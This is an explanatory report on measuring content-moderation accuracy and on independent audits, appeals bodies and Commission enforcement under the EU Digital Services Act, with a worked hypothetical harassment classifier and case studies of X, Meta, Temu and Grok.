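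Dividing successful appeals by all removals is no better. On the hypothetical platform, that gives 3% (1,800 of 60,000), a tenth of the true share of wrongful removals. A company could lower this figure further by making the appeal form harder to find. Meta, by contrast, has four months to simplify appeals under legally binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If many more people appeal as a result, the number of reversals may rise without any increase in mistakes.

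Appeals are still useful evidence about particular failures, as the Colombian police cartoon showed. Internal auditors can draw a random sample of removals and compare it with the appeals to find out who isn't appealing. If speakers of the minority language wrote 30% of the wrongly removed posts but filed only 10% of the successful appeals, the appeals process is probably failing them too.

### Appeals Centre Europe

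Users who lose an appeal to the platform, or don't want to make one, can take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21 of the DSA. One such body is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which is free for users and decides whether a platform followed its own rules. Its decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with it in good faith. According to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*, the centre began with a one-time grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board and now charges platforms a fee for each case. The centre says it is independent of Meta. The fees give it a financial reason to attract disputes.

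Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre made 10,285 decisions, but in 7,378 of them the platform had not supplied the content, and the centre found for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them (59%). Including the default decisions would raise the figure to 88%, but they reflect platforms' poor cooperation and are not evidence of poor moderation.

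Even the 59% depends on which users bring cases and which cases the centre can review. Users have to know that the centre exists, complete a form in one of seven languages, and raise a matter within its remit, which excludes copyright, hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material. The platform then has to hand over the content, unless the disputed post is still online and the centre can follow the link. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and nobody outside Meta can tell whether those cases were typical.

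The centre disagreed with 52% of the decisions to remove content, 63% of the decisions to leave it up, and 35% of the account suspensions it could review. For bullying and harassment, it overturned 17 of 40 removals and 29 of 79 decisions to leave a post up. This sample is far too small and selective to estimate the precision or recall of a harassment classifier.

Three campaigning organisations brought more than 1,000 of the disputes about content left online, roughly half of those the centre reviewed. They look for hate speech that platforms have missed, and the centre agreed with them in 68% of cases. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84%, mostly over posts in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that nobody had assessed. The 84% covers only the disputes digiQ brought, so it isn't the share of user-reported Slovak posts that platforms wrongly leave up. It is still a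 good reason for an internal auditor to measure recall on a random sample of Slovak posts.

Newer figures show how quickly the mix of cases can change the result. From October 2025 to September 2026, the centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review (Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026)). The two reporting periods overlap by six months, so they are not independent. Platforms may have become worse at moderation, but the centre had also begun to hear many more cases about scams. It had reviewed only 45 decisions to leave up possible scams by the end of March, but more than 1,000 by September. In 86% of those, it found that the content broke the platform's rules, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*.

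User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026), which two of its staff wrote with a trust-and-safety company, reports that missing information is again part of the explanation. Among cases where User Rights expected the platform to provide restricted content, it decided 66% without full information, nearly always for the user. In cases with a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time, close to the Appeals Centre's latest figure of 74%, although the two bodies hear different disputes.

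In 2025, YouTube said that Appeals Centre Europe had not "put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for it to share users' data (Black Belt News Network). Privacy was a reasonable concern, since disputes can involve deleted posts and suspended accounts. YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, but the centre says Google supplied only two of the more than 850 pieces of content it requested in the year to September 2026. YouTube has also pointed to its own appeals system and says the DSA's dispute process doesn't cover comments. The other companies in the centre's first report did not immediately respond to Courthouse News.

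Winning a case often makes little difference to the user. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' disputes and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. User Rights found that TikTok ultimately handled nearly 90% of content in line with its recommendations, while Meta's platforms did so for around 13%. A platform may have good reasons to reject an outside decision, but it should at least record them, because internal auditors need to examine disputed labels.

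### What a useful error figure should state

In the dispute over the Colombian cartoon, Meta argued that error rates could confuse people without context. A company can answer that concern by publishing the context. For the precision of its harassment system, the hypothetical platform might publish this:

| Detail | What the platform could state |
|---|---|
| Population | Posts that software removed for harassment, excluding removals by people |
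| Sampling | 1,000 of 60,000 removals, chosen at random |
| Labeller | Trained reviewers, with experts checking their labels under the rule in force |
| Threshold | The automatic removal threshold, with the date of its last change |
| Language | Both languages together, with a separate result for each |
| Period | One day, so the result may not hold for the whole month |
| Uncertainty | 70%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 73%, or a range of 62% to 77% depending on how one counts disputed posts |

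The population matters most because it determines what the figure measures. A reader could see at once that this figure covers removals and does not measure missed harassment. The platform would need to publish recall separately, using a sample of posts left up. Recall estimated from the stratified sample would be 84%, with an interval of roughly 79% to 90%.

The exact threshold is less informative, since a score of 0.9 may mean something quite different from one classifier to another. Publishing it might also help people evade the system. Publishing the date of the last change does not help them, and it lets readers see when a new threshold has made two periods hard to compare.

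Publishing separate results for 24 languages would take a lot of labelling. A random sample of 1,000 removals might contain ten in Maltese, and if seven of them were correct, the 95% interval for precision would run from about 35% to 93%. The platform could sample extra posts in its smaller languages or combine several months of data. If it can do neither, it should publish the wide interval so that Maltese speakers know how few removals in their language the company has checked.

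Companies have a reason to prefer vaguer figures. A platform that measures recall across all its posts will usually look worse than one that measures it only on posts its systems have already flagged. Unless the Commission requires every platform to use the same population of posts, companies that report more honestly will appear to have worse software.

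## Independent audits under the EU Digital Services Act

Outsiders can check a platform's published error rates for consistency, but verifying them requires access to the platform's records, which the DSA gives to independent auditors. Under Article 37, every very large online platform or search engine must pay an outside organisation to audit it at least once a year. The audit covers the company's duties on users' notices, appeals, transparency reports and systemic risks, among others. It also covers any commitments the company has made under the act's codes of conduct. The code on disinformation became subject to these audits in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026).

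None of these duties sets a minimum precision or recall. If the hypothetical platform had enough EU users to count as very large, it could wrongly remove 18,000 posts a day and still pass its audit, provided its notices, appeals, reports and risk management satisfied the auditor.

### From the contract to the published report

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, and Article 37 sets rules meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. However, an accounting firm may still sell the platform unrelated services, and the platform may hire a different auditor the following year.

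*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed procedure. The platform and its auditor first sign an agreement that lists the duties covered, the timetable, the contacts for data requests and a way to settle disputes. The platform then describes its internal controls, meaning the processes and tests it uses to make sure it complies. It must hand over all its current and past measurements and the benchmarks it uses to judge itself. It also explains its algorithms and which departments make the decisions. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act entitles the auditor to all relevant data, access to the premises and answers to questions.

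Next, the auditor estimates three risks for each duty. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service and of the duty. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own controls fail to catch an error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. If inherent and control risk are high, the auditor should test more thoroughly to lower detection risk. The auditor also sets the audit criteria and a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors would affect the conclusion. For example, the auditor might decide that the hypothetical platform fails if more than 2% of removals lack a statement of reasons.

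The delegated regulation distinguishes analysis from tests. An auditor who compares the platform's 60,000 logged removals with the number of statements it sent is analysing existing information, while one who posts trial messages to see which ones the software removes is running a test. The auditor must test the internal controls and analyse compliance with every duty, including the role of algorithms. Tests of the algorithms themselves are required only if the auditor reasonably doubts compliance or considers such tests necessary.

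Samples must represent the whole audited period and account for personalisation, groups such as minors, and changes to the service. The internal auditors of the harassment system sampled 1,000 removals from a single day, so an outside auditor couldn't rely on that sample for a conclusion about a year.

The auditor gives one of three conclusions on each of the platform's duties. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor has remarks about the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements. "Negative" means it did not comply. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Each conclusion requires reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why in a disclaimer of opinion.

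Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable for them. The platform then has one month to adopt an implementation report, which must explain why it rejected any recommendation and describe what it has done instead. It must publish the audit and implementation reports within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential information from the public versions. Some of the evidence can be more than a year old by then. X's second audit covered August 2024 to June 2025, and the reports from that round came out in late November 2025.

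### What an outside auditor can reuse

The outside auditor receives internal audit records when the platform discloses its internal controls. If the platform uses the precision of its harassment system to monitor compliance, it must supply the 70% result and the 75% benchmark that the system missed. The auditor can use these figures to decide what to examine. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, the accounting firm BDO's 2025 audit of X, lists internal audit reports on topics such as content moderation among its planning material.

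An internal finding can also oblige the outside auditor to run tests. On the hypothetical platform, the gap in wrongful removals between the two languages is a good reason to doubt that the company enforces its rules objectively, as Article 14 requires. If the company had never compared the two languages, its auditor would have less reason for doubt, but a conscientious auditor would treat the missing comparison as a weak control and test the software anyway.

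The system map and threshold history are fairly safe to reuse once the auditor has checked some entries against the logs. The auditor needs to measure the error rates again, because the company drew the sample and employs the people who labelled it. A smaller sample may be enough. If the auditor draws 400 removals from the logs and its own reviewers find that 276 broke the rule, the estimated precision is 69%, with a 95% interval of 64.5% to 73.5%. This agrees with the internal result, and the whole interval is below 75%.

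To check recall, the auditor also needs its own sample of posts the system left up. The auditor's reviewers should work from the written policy, not the company's outdated labelling guide.

### The rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Nineteen platforms and search engines published the first audits at the end of 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. FTI Consulting audited X. According to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), an article by KPMG staff in Compact, nearly all the reports included negative conclusions, though Wikipedia's did not.

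A platform can get a negative audit opinion for failing one duty out of dozens. Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that most of the reports revealed few substantive breaches. The reports also left large gaps. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, all because of Commission investigations. The 14 included the duties to give users a statement of reasons, to offer them an appeals system and to send the statements to the public database. KPMG left out six provisions for TikTok, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risks.

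Albert found that the auditors' conclusions on systemic risks were mostly positive, some with comments. Only X received negative ones, while AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers. Many of the recommendations were about paperwork. The DSA requires a platform to assess its risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this assessment, but did not identify any launch that should have had one.

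In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied how the first 19 audits dealt with transparency and found significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their reporting duties. She takes these as evidence that legally required figures still need checking. She compares the task to auditing a bank, where the auditor examines the procedures for spotting suspicious activity rather than every transaction. But financial auditors have had decades to develop common standards, whereas the platforms in the first round still used different formats and measures.

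Six more services were due to join the second round in 2025. KPMG (2026) found that two of them, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had published no audit report by December 2025. That left 23 services, the figure given in the Compact article by KPMG employees Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026). Of the original 19, only AliExpress and X had changed auditors.

The third round of audits was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir report that, in one audit already published, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that argument. An auditor can therefore challenge the substance of a company's reasoning, but Pornhub has not yet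 changed its policy after two negative conclusions.

FTI was also judging the duty to protect minors, on which the Commission had issued guidelines in July 2025. Most companies compared their practices with those guidelines in the 2026 reports. Auditors have no comparable guidelines for deciding how many wrongful removals are too many.

The 2026 reports also contain moderation figures that auditors should examine. TikTok said in its risk assessment that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. An auditor could estimate how much TikTok missed by having reviewers check a sample of unlabelled videos, though reviewers would also struggle to recognise the most convincing synthetic videos.

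More companies will soon need auditors. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Roblox and Reddit as very large platforms, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

### What BDO checked at X

BDO's audit report on X lists the steps the auditors took for each duty. The team included accountants, information-systems auditors and people with experience in data science. They checked X's controls by questioning staff, watching processes and inspecting records. The public version redacts many of the items they inspected and gives no sample sizes, so readers can't tell, for example, how many appeals BDO examined.

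| Duty | What BDO examined | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the rules diligently, objectively and proportionately | X's rules and terms of service | Positive |
| Publish moderation figures | Whether the report contained the required categories | Positive |
| Give users a statement of reasons | Templates and examples of notices | Positive |
| Handle appeals fairly and under qualified staff | Procedures and records of decisions | Positive |
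| Send statements to the public database | An automatic hourly transfer and examples of statements | Positive |
| Publish accuracy for each official EU language | Whether X had published the figures | Positive |
| Decide on users' notices diligently and tell them the outcome | Nothing | None |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Nothing | None |

None of the published steps involved judging whether a removal was correct. BDO assessed whether X enforced its rules fairly by asking the company and reading the rules. That can establish that X had suitable policies, but not that its software or moderators applied them properly. BDO also checked that X had recorded its grounds for reversing decisions on appeal, restored the content in time and told the user. These checks would detect administrative failures in the appeals process, but not the rejection of valid appeals.

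BDO treated the accuracy figures similarly. It said its substantive testing focused on the accuracy and completeness of transparency reports, but its published steps for the error rates describe only confirming that X had published them. An auditor with access to the logs could have sampled decisions in one language and recalculated the error rate.

BDO also reached a positive conclusion on X's compliance with the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which X joined in January 2025. It noted that X had documented performance indicators and information about its moderation of hate speech. BDO wrote only "Not applicable" under the results of its tests.

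X's later record suggests that a positive audit conclusion can quickly go out of date. BDO found that X sent statements to the public database without undue delay and published accuracy figures for every official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues found gaps in both the submissions and the figures, beginning in the next half-year. BDO may have been right about the period it examined, and it warned that its conclusions might not hold later.

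BDO rated both the inherent risk and the control risk of the database duty as high. In its risk table, every duty with a high rating for either risk has a medium detection risk, and only duties with neither rated high have a low detection risk. One would expect the opposite if BDO tested most thoroughly where the risk was greatest.

BDO found nothing to test for 14 provisions, including one that requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. BDO reported that X made no such suspensions in ten months, which is surprising for a network of its size. It still rated all 14 provisions "positive with comments" because X had procedures in case they were needed.

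BDO's report also shows signs of carelessness. It says that X "partially complied" with the duty to explain its moderation in its terms, but rates X positive on that duty. It mentions 75 conclusions in one place, but elsewhere counts 51 positive ones plus the 14 with nothing to test, and its appendix covers 76 paragraphs of the law. These slips don't prove that any conclusion was wrong, but they matter in a document meant to verify another company's figures.

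BDO gave no conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating. They covered systemic risks, users' notices, deceptive design, the public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. BDO wrote that its overall opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments", but called it negative because of the missing conclusions. Under the delegated regulation, a negative opinion requires at least one negative conclusion, and BDO had none. A reader who saw only the word "negative" could easily assume that BDO had proved a breach, when it had lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion.

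### How X replaced its auditor

The year before, by contrast, FTI judged X's compliance with the duties under investigation, even though the Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023. According to Albert, FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from data, but did not provide it. FTI also criticised the company's policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which more borderline posts stay up but fewer people see them. X had counted this only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to consider the risk of leaving the posts up as well.

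| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider how the platform's systems affect risks | Negative | No conclusion |
| Take measures to reduce the risks | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | No conclusion | Positive |

FTI also withheld some conclusions, but for a different reason. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) gives no conclusion on duties where the evidence was insufficient for any level of assurance. For example, FTI couldn't verify that X had kept the documents, or even that they had all existed.

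X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. In its implementation report, it cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the risk that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. It then agreed terms with BDO in March 2025, seven months into the period BDO would audit.

Albert believes X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinion. The auditor, BDO, belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group had advised its members that, in many cases, they should not give a conclusion on any duty the Commission was investigating. The timing supports Albert's interpretation but doesn't prove it. The DSA lets platforms change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require periodic changes to protect the auditor's independence.

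Whatever X's motive for changing auditors, the public lost a way to measure its progress, because a second audit by FTI could have established whether X had fixed the problems found in the first. Requiring a new auditor to follow up each of its predecessor's negative findings would address this loss without forcing a platform to keep the same firm.

### Companies that write their own criteria

Auditors also rely heavily on platforms to interpret the law. The DSA contains many vague terms, such as "promptly" and "undue delay", that someone has to define before auditors can test compliance. In the audits of X and Facebook, the companies supplied the definitions.

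| Term | Company's definition |
|---|---|
| "Promptly" reporting a threat to someone's life | X: within 24 hours |
| Confirming receipt of a notice without "undue delay" | X: within 7 days |
| "Diligent, objective and proportionate" enforcement | X: "Performed in accordance with X's policies" |
| Handling appeals in a "timely" way | Facebook: within 72 hours |
| "Frequently" posting manifestly illegal content | Facebook: at least seven violations in a year |

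X's definition of fair enforcement is circular, because moderators who followed its policies perfectly would count as objective even if those policies treated one group unfairly. Seven days is also a generous limit for an automatic confirmation. Facebook's rule seems lenient to Holznagel because the seventh violation leads only to a 24-hour block.

EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook audit where EY questioned any of Meta's definitions. In his view, an auditor who works this way measures compliance with the platform's reading of the DSA, although Article 37 requires an assessment of compliance with the DSA itself.

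The delegated regulation contributes to this problem by requiring auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this requirement concerns methods of measurement and leaves interpretation of the law to the auditor. The range of audit conclusions supports his reading, because auditors can choose "positive with comments" specifically to criticise a benchmark. That option would make little sense if they had to accept whatever the platform supplied.

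FTI, for example, took a more independent approach to assessing whether X's terms were clear and intelligible, as the DSA requires. It ran readability tests on them and disclosed the standard it used. Publishing the companies' definitions has also been useful because outsiders can now argue about them.

BDO also left materiality thresholds out of its criteria, stating for every duty that it had applied none, so readers don't know how many late or missing notices would have been too many.

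### No assurance on the algorithms

The auditors did little testing that might surprise a platform. To check whether Facebook confirmed users' notices, EY inspected "a submission" and saw that a confirmation went out automatically. Holznagel would have preferred auditors to send many notices and see what happened, as was done under Germany's earlier law on illegal content. On the hypothetical platform, an auditor could report 200 posts that its own reviewers agreed were harassment, then record how many the company removed and how long it took.

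Auditors have also stated that they don't vouch for the algorithms. In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), EY wrote that it gave no opinion "nor any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documentation, and found that the main parameters of its recommender system matched those the company had made public. However, this match doesn't show whether the system recommends harmful videos.

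Holznagel considers the statement a surrender. EY did examine the algorithms as far as it thought the legal duties required, and a more charitable reading is that it wanted to prevent readers from treating a conclusion about those duties as a guarantee that the software worked well. This reading is reasonable for a duty such as listing a recommender system's main parameters. It is much less convincing for published error rates or measures to reduce risk, because nobody can confirm that a classifier makes few mistakes without examining its decisions.

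The rule on reasonable doubts also lets auditors justify not testing an algorithm if they have no reason to distrust it. But they must consider outside evidence when deciding whether to doubt a platform. Holznagel argues that there is so much research, journalism and whistleblower testimony about recommender systems that an auditor could hardly avoid having doubts.

### The auditors' reasons for caution

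Auditors say the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen about platforms it is investigating. BDO added that it lacked documents explaining the reasons and criteria for the investigation. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. For example, an auditor would be embarrassed if it declared X compliant shortly before the Commission imposed a large fine.

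However, this argument would apply to any audit, since somebody else may always have evidence that the auditor lacks. An auditor can also limit its conclusion to what it has examined. Article 37 does not expressly allow auditors to skip duties under investigation. Holznagel also rejects the other possible excuses, noting for instance that platforms can redact confidential findings from the public version of the report and that EY said Meta had cooperated fully. Under the delegated regulation, the opening of an investigation would more naturally count as a reason for doubt, and so for more testing.

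Albert notes that the practice could also leave these duties unaudited for years if auditors wait until a platform has exhausted its appeals against a decision. He reports that the Commission has not formally addressed the issue, so auditors can continue the practice.

Their complaint about missing benchmarks has more substance. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks but contains no figures, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether the harassment system, with its 84% recall, is effective. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), which is critical of the audits, also warns that very rigid standards would not suit the variety of platforms or the pace at which algorithms change.

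Reasonable assurance is also hard to reach. With 1,000 sampled removals, for example, an auditor couldn't tell whether a system with a precision of 76% met the 75% minimum. The auditor should then issue a disclaimer unless it can get a far larger sample. That auditor has at least looked at the evidence, whereas one who stops because of an investigation may never draw the sample.

### Testing with simulated users

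Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors in the first round of audits checked YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok against the same duties concerning recommender systems, targeted advertising and minors. They found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They argue that checking documents and controls at a single point in time suits a financial ledger better than a system that responds differently to each user.

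One proposed method is for auditors to simulate users and record how the platform reacts. An auditor might create one account for a 14-year-old and another for an adult, play the same football videos on both, and compare the advertisements shown. If the advertisements on the teenager's account begin to match the videos, the platform may be profiling a minor.

This could expose problems that don't appear in documents. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok offered explanations would have missed that these were false.

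The proposal concerns recommender systems and advertising, but an auditor could adapt it to moderation, where it would work much better for some failures than for others.

| Moderation failure | What simulated users could reveal |
|---|---|
| Teenagers see too much abuse | How much appears in the feeds of test accounts |
| The platform ignores users' reports | How many reports of clear violations lead to action |
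| Users get no proper statement of reasons | What the platform sends after removing a test post |
| The software treats languages or groups unequally | Whether it removes one of two matching posts |
| The platform wrongly removes real users' posts | Very little, because the posts have disappeared |
| Successful appeals never reach the training data | Repeated mistakes, but not their cause |

Measuring exposure would take many accounts. Harassment makes up 0.1% of views on the hypothetical platform, so a simulated user who saw 1,000 posts would encounter one harassing post on average and have a 37% chance of seeing none. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the auditor would need about 96,000 views, or 96 accounts that saw 1,000 posts each, and people would have to label every post. In practice the auditor would need more than that, because the posts in one feed tend to resemble each other.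 Solarova and colleagues also cite evidence that choices such as session length can change the result.

An auditor could use simulated users to show that the software removes a particular insult in one language and ignores it in another. To measure how often this difference harms real users, the auditor still needs a random sample from the platform's logs.

Tests on a live service can also expose real users to abuse or get the test accounts banned, as happened to Shukla and colleagues on Twitch. An auditor hired under Article 37 could avoid both problems by asking the platform for a private test copy. The delegated regulation allows for such copies and treats an error or omission in one as a misstatement by the platform. The auditor should therefore run the same harmless posts through the copy and the live service and compare the scores, in case the copy uses a newer model or a different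 threshold.

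## How regulators, courts and oversight bodies use audit findings

Under the DSA, a very large platform must send its complete independent audit report to the European Commission and the regulator in its home country, including any passages it removes from the public version. It doesn't have to send its internal audits, but these can still reach regulators, mainly because the act requires companies to assess their own risks and keep the evidence.

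### Risk assessments and the Commission's powers

Article 34 requires very large platforms to look for "any systemic risks" in the design, functioning or use of their services. Peers lists risks including illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public health and children. A platform must consider whether its moderation system adds to these risks. Article 35 then requires it to take measures to reduce them. The measures mentioned in the EU law journal eucrim include changes to moderation, recommender and advertising systems, and the use of trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority.

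On the hypothetical platform, speakers of the minority language are almost four times as likely to lose a permitted post, which is evidence of a risk to free expression and equal treatment. The 8,000 harassing posts that the software misses each day are also relevant, since some are probably illegal. If the company bases its risk assessment on the internal audit, it has to keep the audit as a supporting document for at least three years and give it to the Commission on request.

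The Commission can also ask for more than the company chose to include. Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, allows it to require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Article 72 allows it to order access to databases and algorithms and to make the company keep documents (Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025)). Officials can inspect the company's premises. At the hypothetical platform, they could ask for the threshold history, the ranking of possible failures, and any memo in which an executive accepted 18,000 wrongful removals a day.

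National regulators can demand information from the firms that carry out the independent audits, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. In principle, they could use this power to obtain details that an auditor left out of its report, such as sample sizes.

### Data for researchers

Article 40 also gives outside researchers a way to check a platform's claims. A national regulator can approve researchers who study systemic risks ("vetted researchers") and then order the platform to give them non-public data. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* records that the Commission adopted the detailed rules on 2 July 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes strict safeguards and a central portal for requests, but expects practical difficulties.

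A vetted researcher could ask the hypothetical platform for a random sample of the posts it left up, with their classifier scores, and estimate recall independently in each language. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) write in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that the platform could object to handing over the data, but would then have to offer an effective alternative. They consider it less clear whether researchers can access the technical infrastructure on which the algorithms run.

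Researchers have struggled to get even public data. By May 2024, X had rejected 95.8% of their applications, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The companies could still reply before a final decision.

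### Cases about poor risk assessments

The Commission's requests for information have mostly concerned systemic risks, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*. Several independent auditors have declined to give conclusions on the duties concerning these risks, which may help explain why audits hardly feature in public information about the Commission's cases.

In May 2026, the Commission fined the marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. This was the largest DSA fine to that point, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. Temu's 2024 assessment had relied on general information about online shopping (Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The Commission's evidence included Temu's next risk assessment, third-party submissions, and data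 from customs and product safety authorities (PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with EUR200m DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026)).

Temu's own assessments were therefore central to the case. An independent audit probably mattered little, since Temu had not published one by December 2025. The Commission regards a failure to assess risks properly as "a particularly serious infringement", according to EUbusiness' *EU fines Temu EUR 200m for selling illegal products* (2026).

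On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the risk from scam advertising was (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four yearly reports. The Commission also criticised Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam ads. If it confirms these findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

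The evidence came from public sources, Meta's replies to the Commission, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The public sources may include the internal documents that Reuters reported on, but the Commission hasn't said so or mentioned an audit. If those documents are accurate, Meta had measured the problem, and its failure was in how it used the results.

In a third case, X did not assess Grok, its built-in chatbot, in any of its three yearly risk reports, and in one of them it classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. They created at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

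The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026 into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok (eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission had not announced a decision by early December. Vergnolle argues that Grok is part of X's service, or at least a related system, and so should have been covered in X's risk reports. The independent audits can't have helped the Commission much, because X's auditor for 2025 gave no conclusion on systemic risks. An internal auditor who mapped every system that could put an image on X would have had good reason to include Grok.

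### Meta's commitments on reports and appeals

The Commission also preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Meta offered to change both processes. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made these commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

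EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that people will be able to reach Meta's reporting form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories such as fraud, without having to give a legal explanation, and Meta will remove prompts urging them to consult a lawyer first. Users who appeal will get a text box to explain their case and can attach up to three files.

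heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* reports that Commission officials cited "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms. Nothing public suggests that an internal or independent audit contributed to the Commission's accusation. In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's appeals system because the Commission was already investigating it.

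Better forms don't necessarily make moderation decisions more accurate. Suppose the hypothetical platform made the same changes and users appealed 20% of wrongful removals instead of 10%. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the platform would restore 3,600 permitted posts a day instead of 1,800. The other 14,400 wrongly removed posts would stay down, and the precision of the original removals would still be 70%.

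Martha Dimitratou of the campaign group Repro Uncensored wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and how much of that work it will automate. Her organisation documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, and she says account holders' attempts to get redress under the DSA have mostly failed. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content (*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026). It can open new proceedings but currently has none against Meta over moderation or complaints. Other parts of the case continue, including the one on the visibility of political content (The Brussels Times).

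### An audit as part of the remedy

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not directly over the accuracy of its moderation. The case is useful mainly because Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the full decision in January 2026, which the Commission had not done.

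The evidence in the decision includes X's answers, interviews with experts, independent studies and the Commission's own tests. One study found that X's archive contained only 58% of the ads shown to a sample of French users. The researchers in effect measured the archive's recall without access to X's internal records. The Commission also found that the archive took 3 minutes and 20 seconds to produce any report, even an empty one. Fabbri doesn't mention audits among the evidence.

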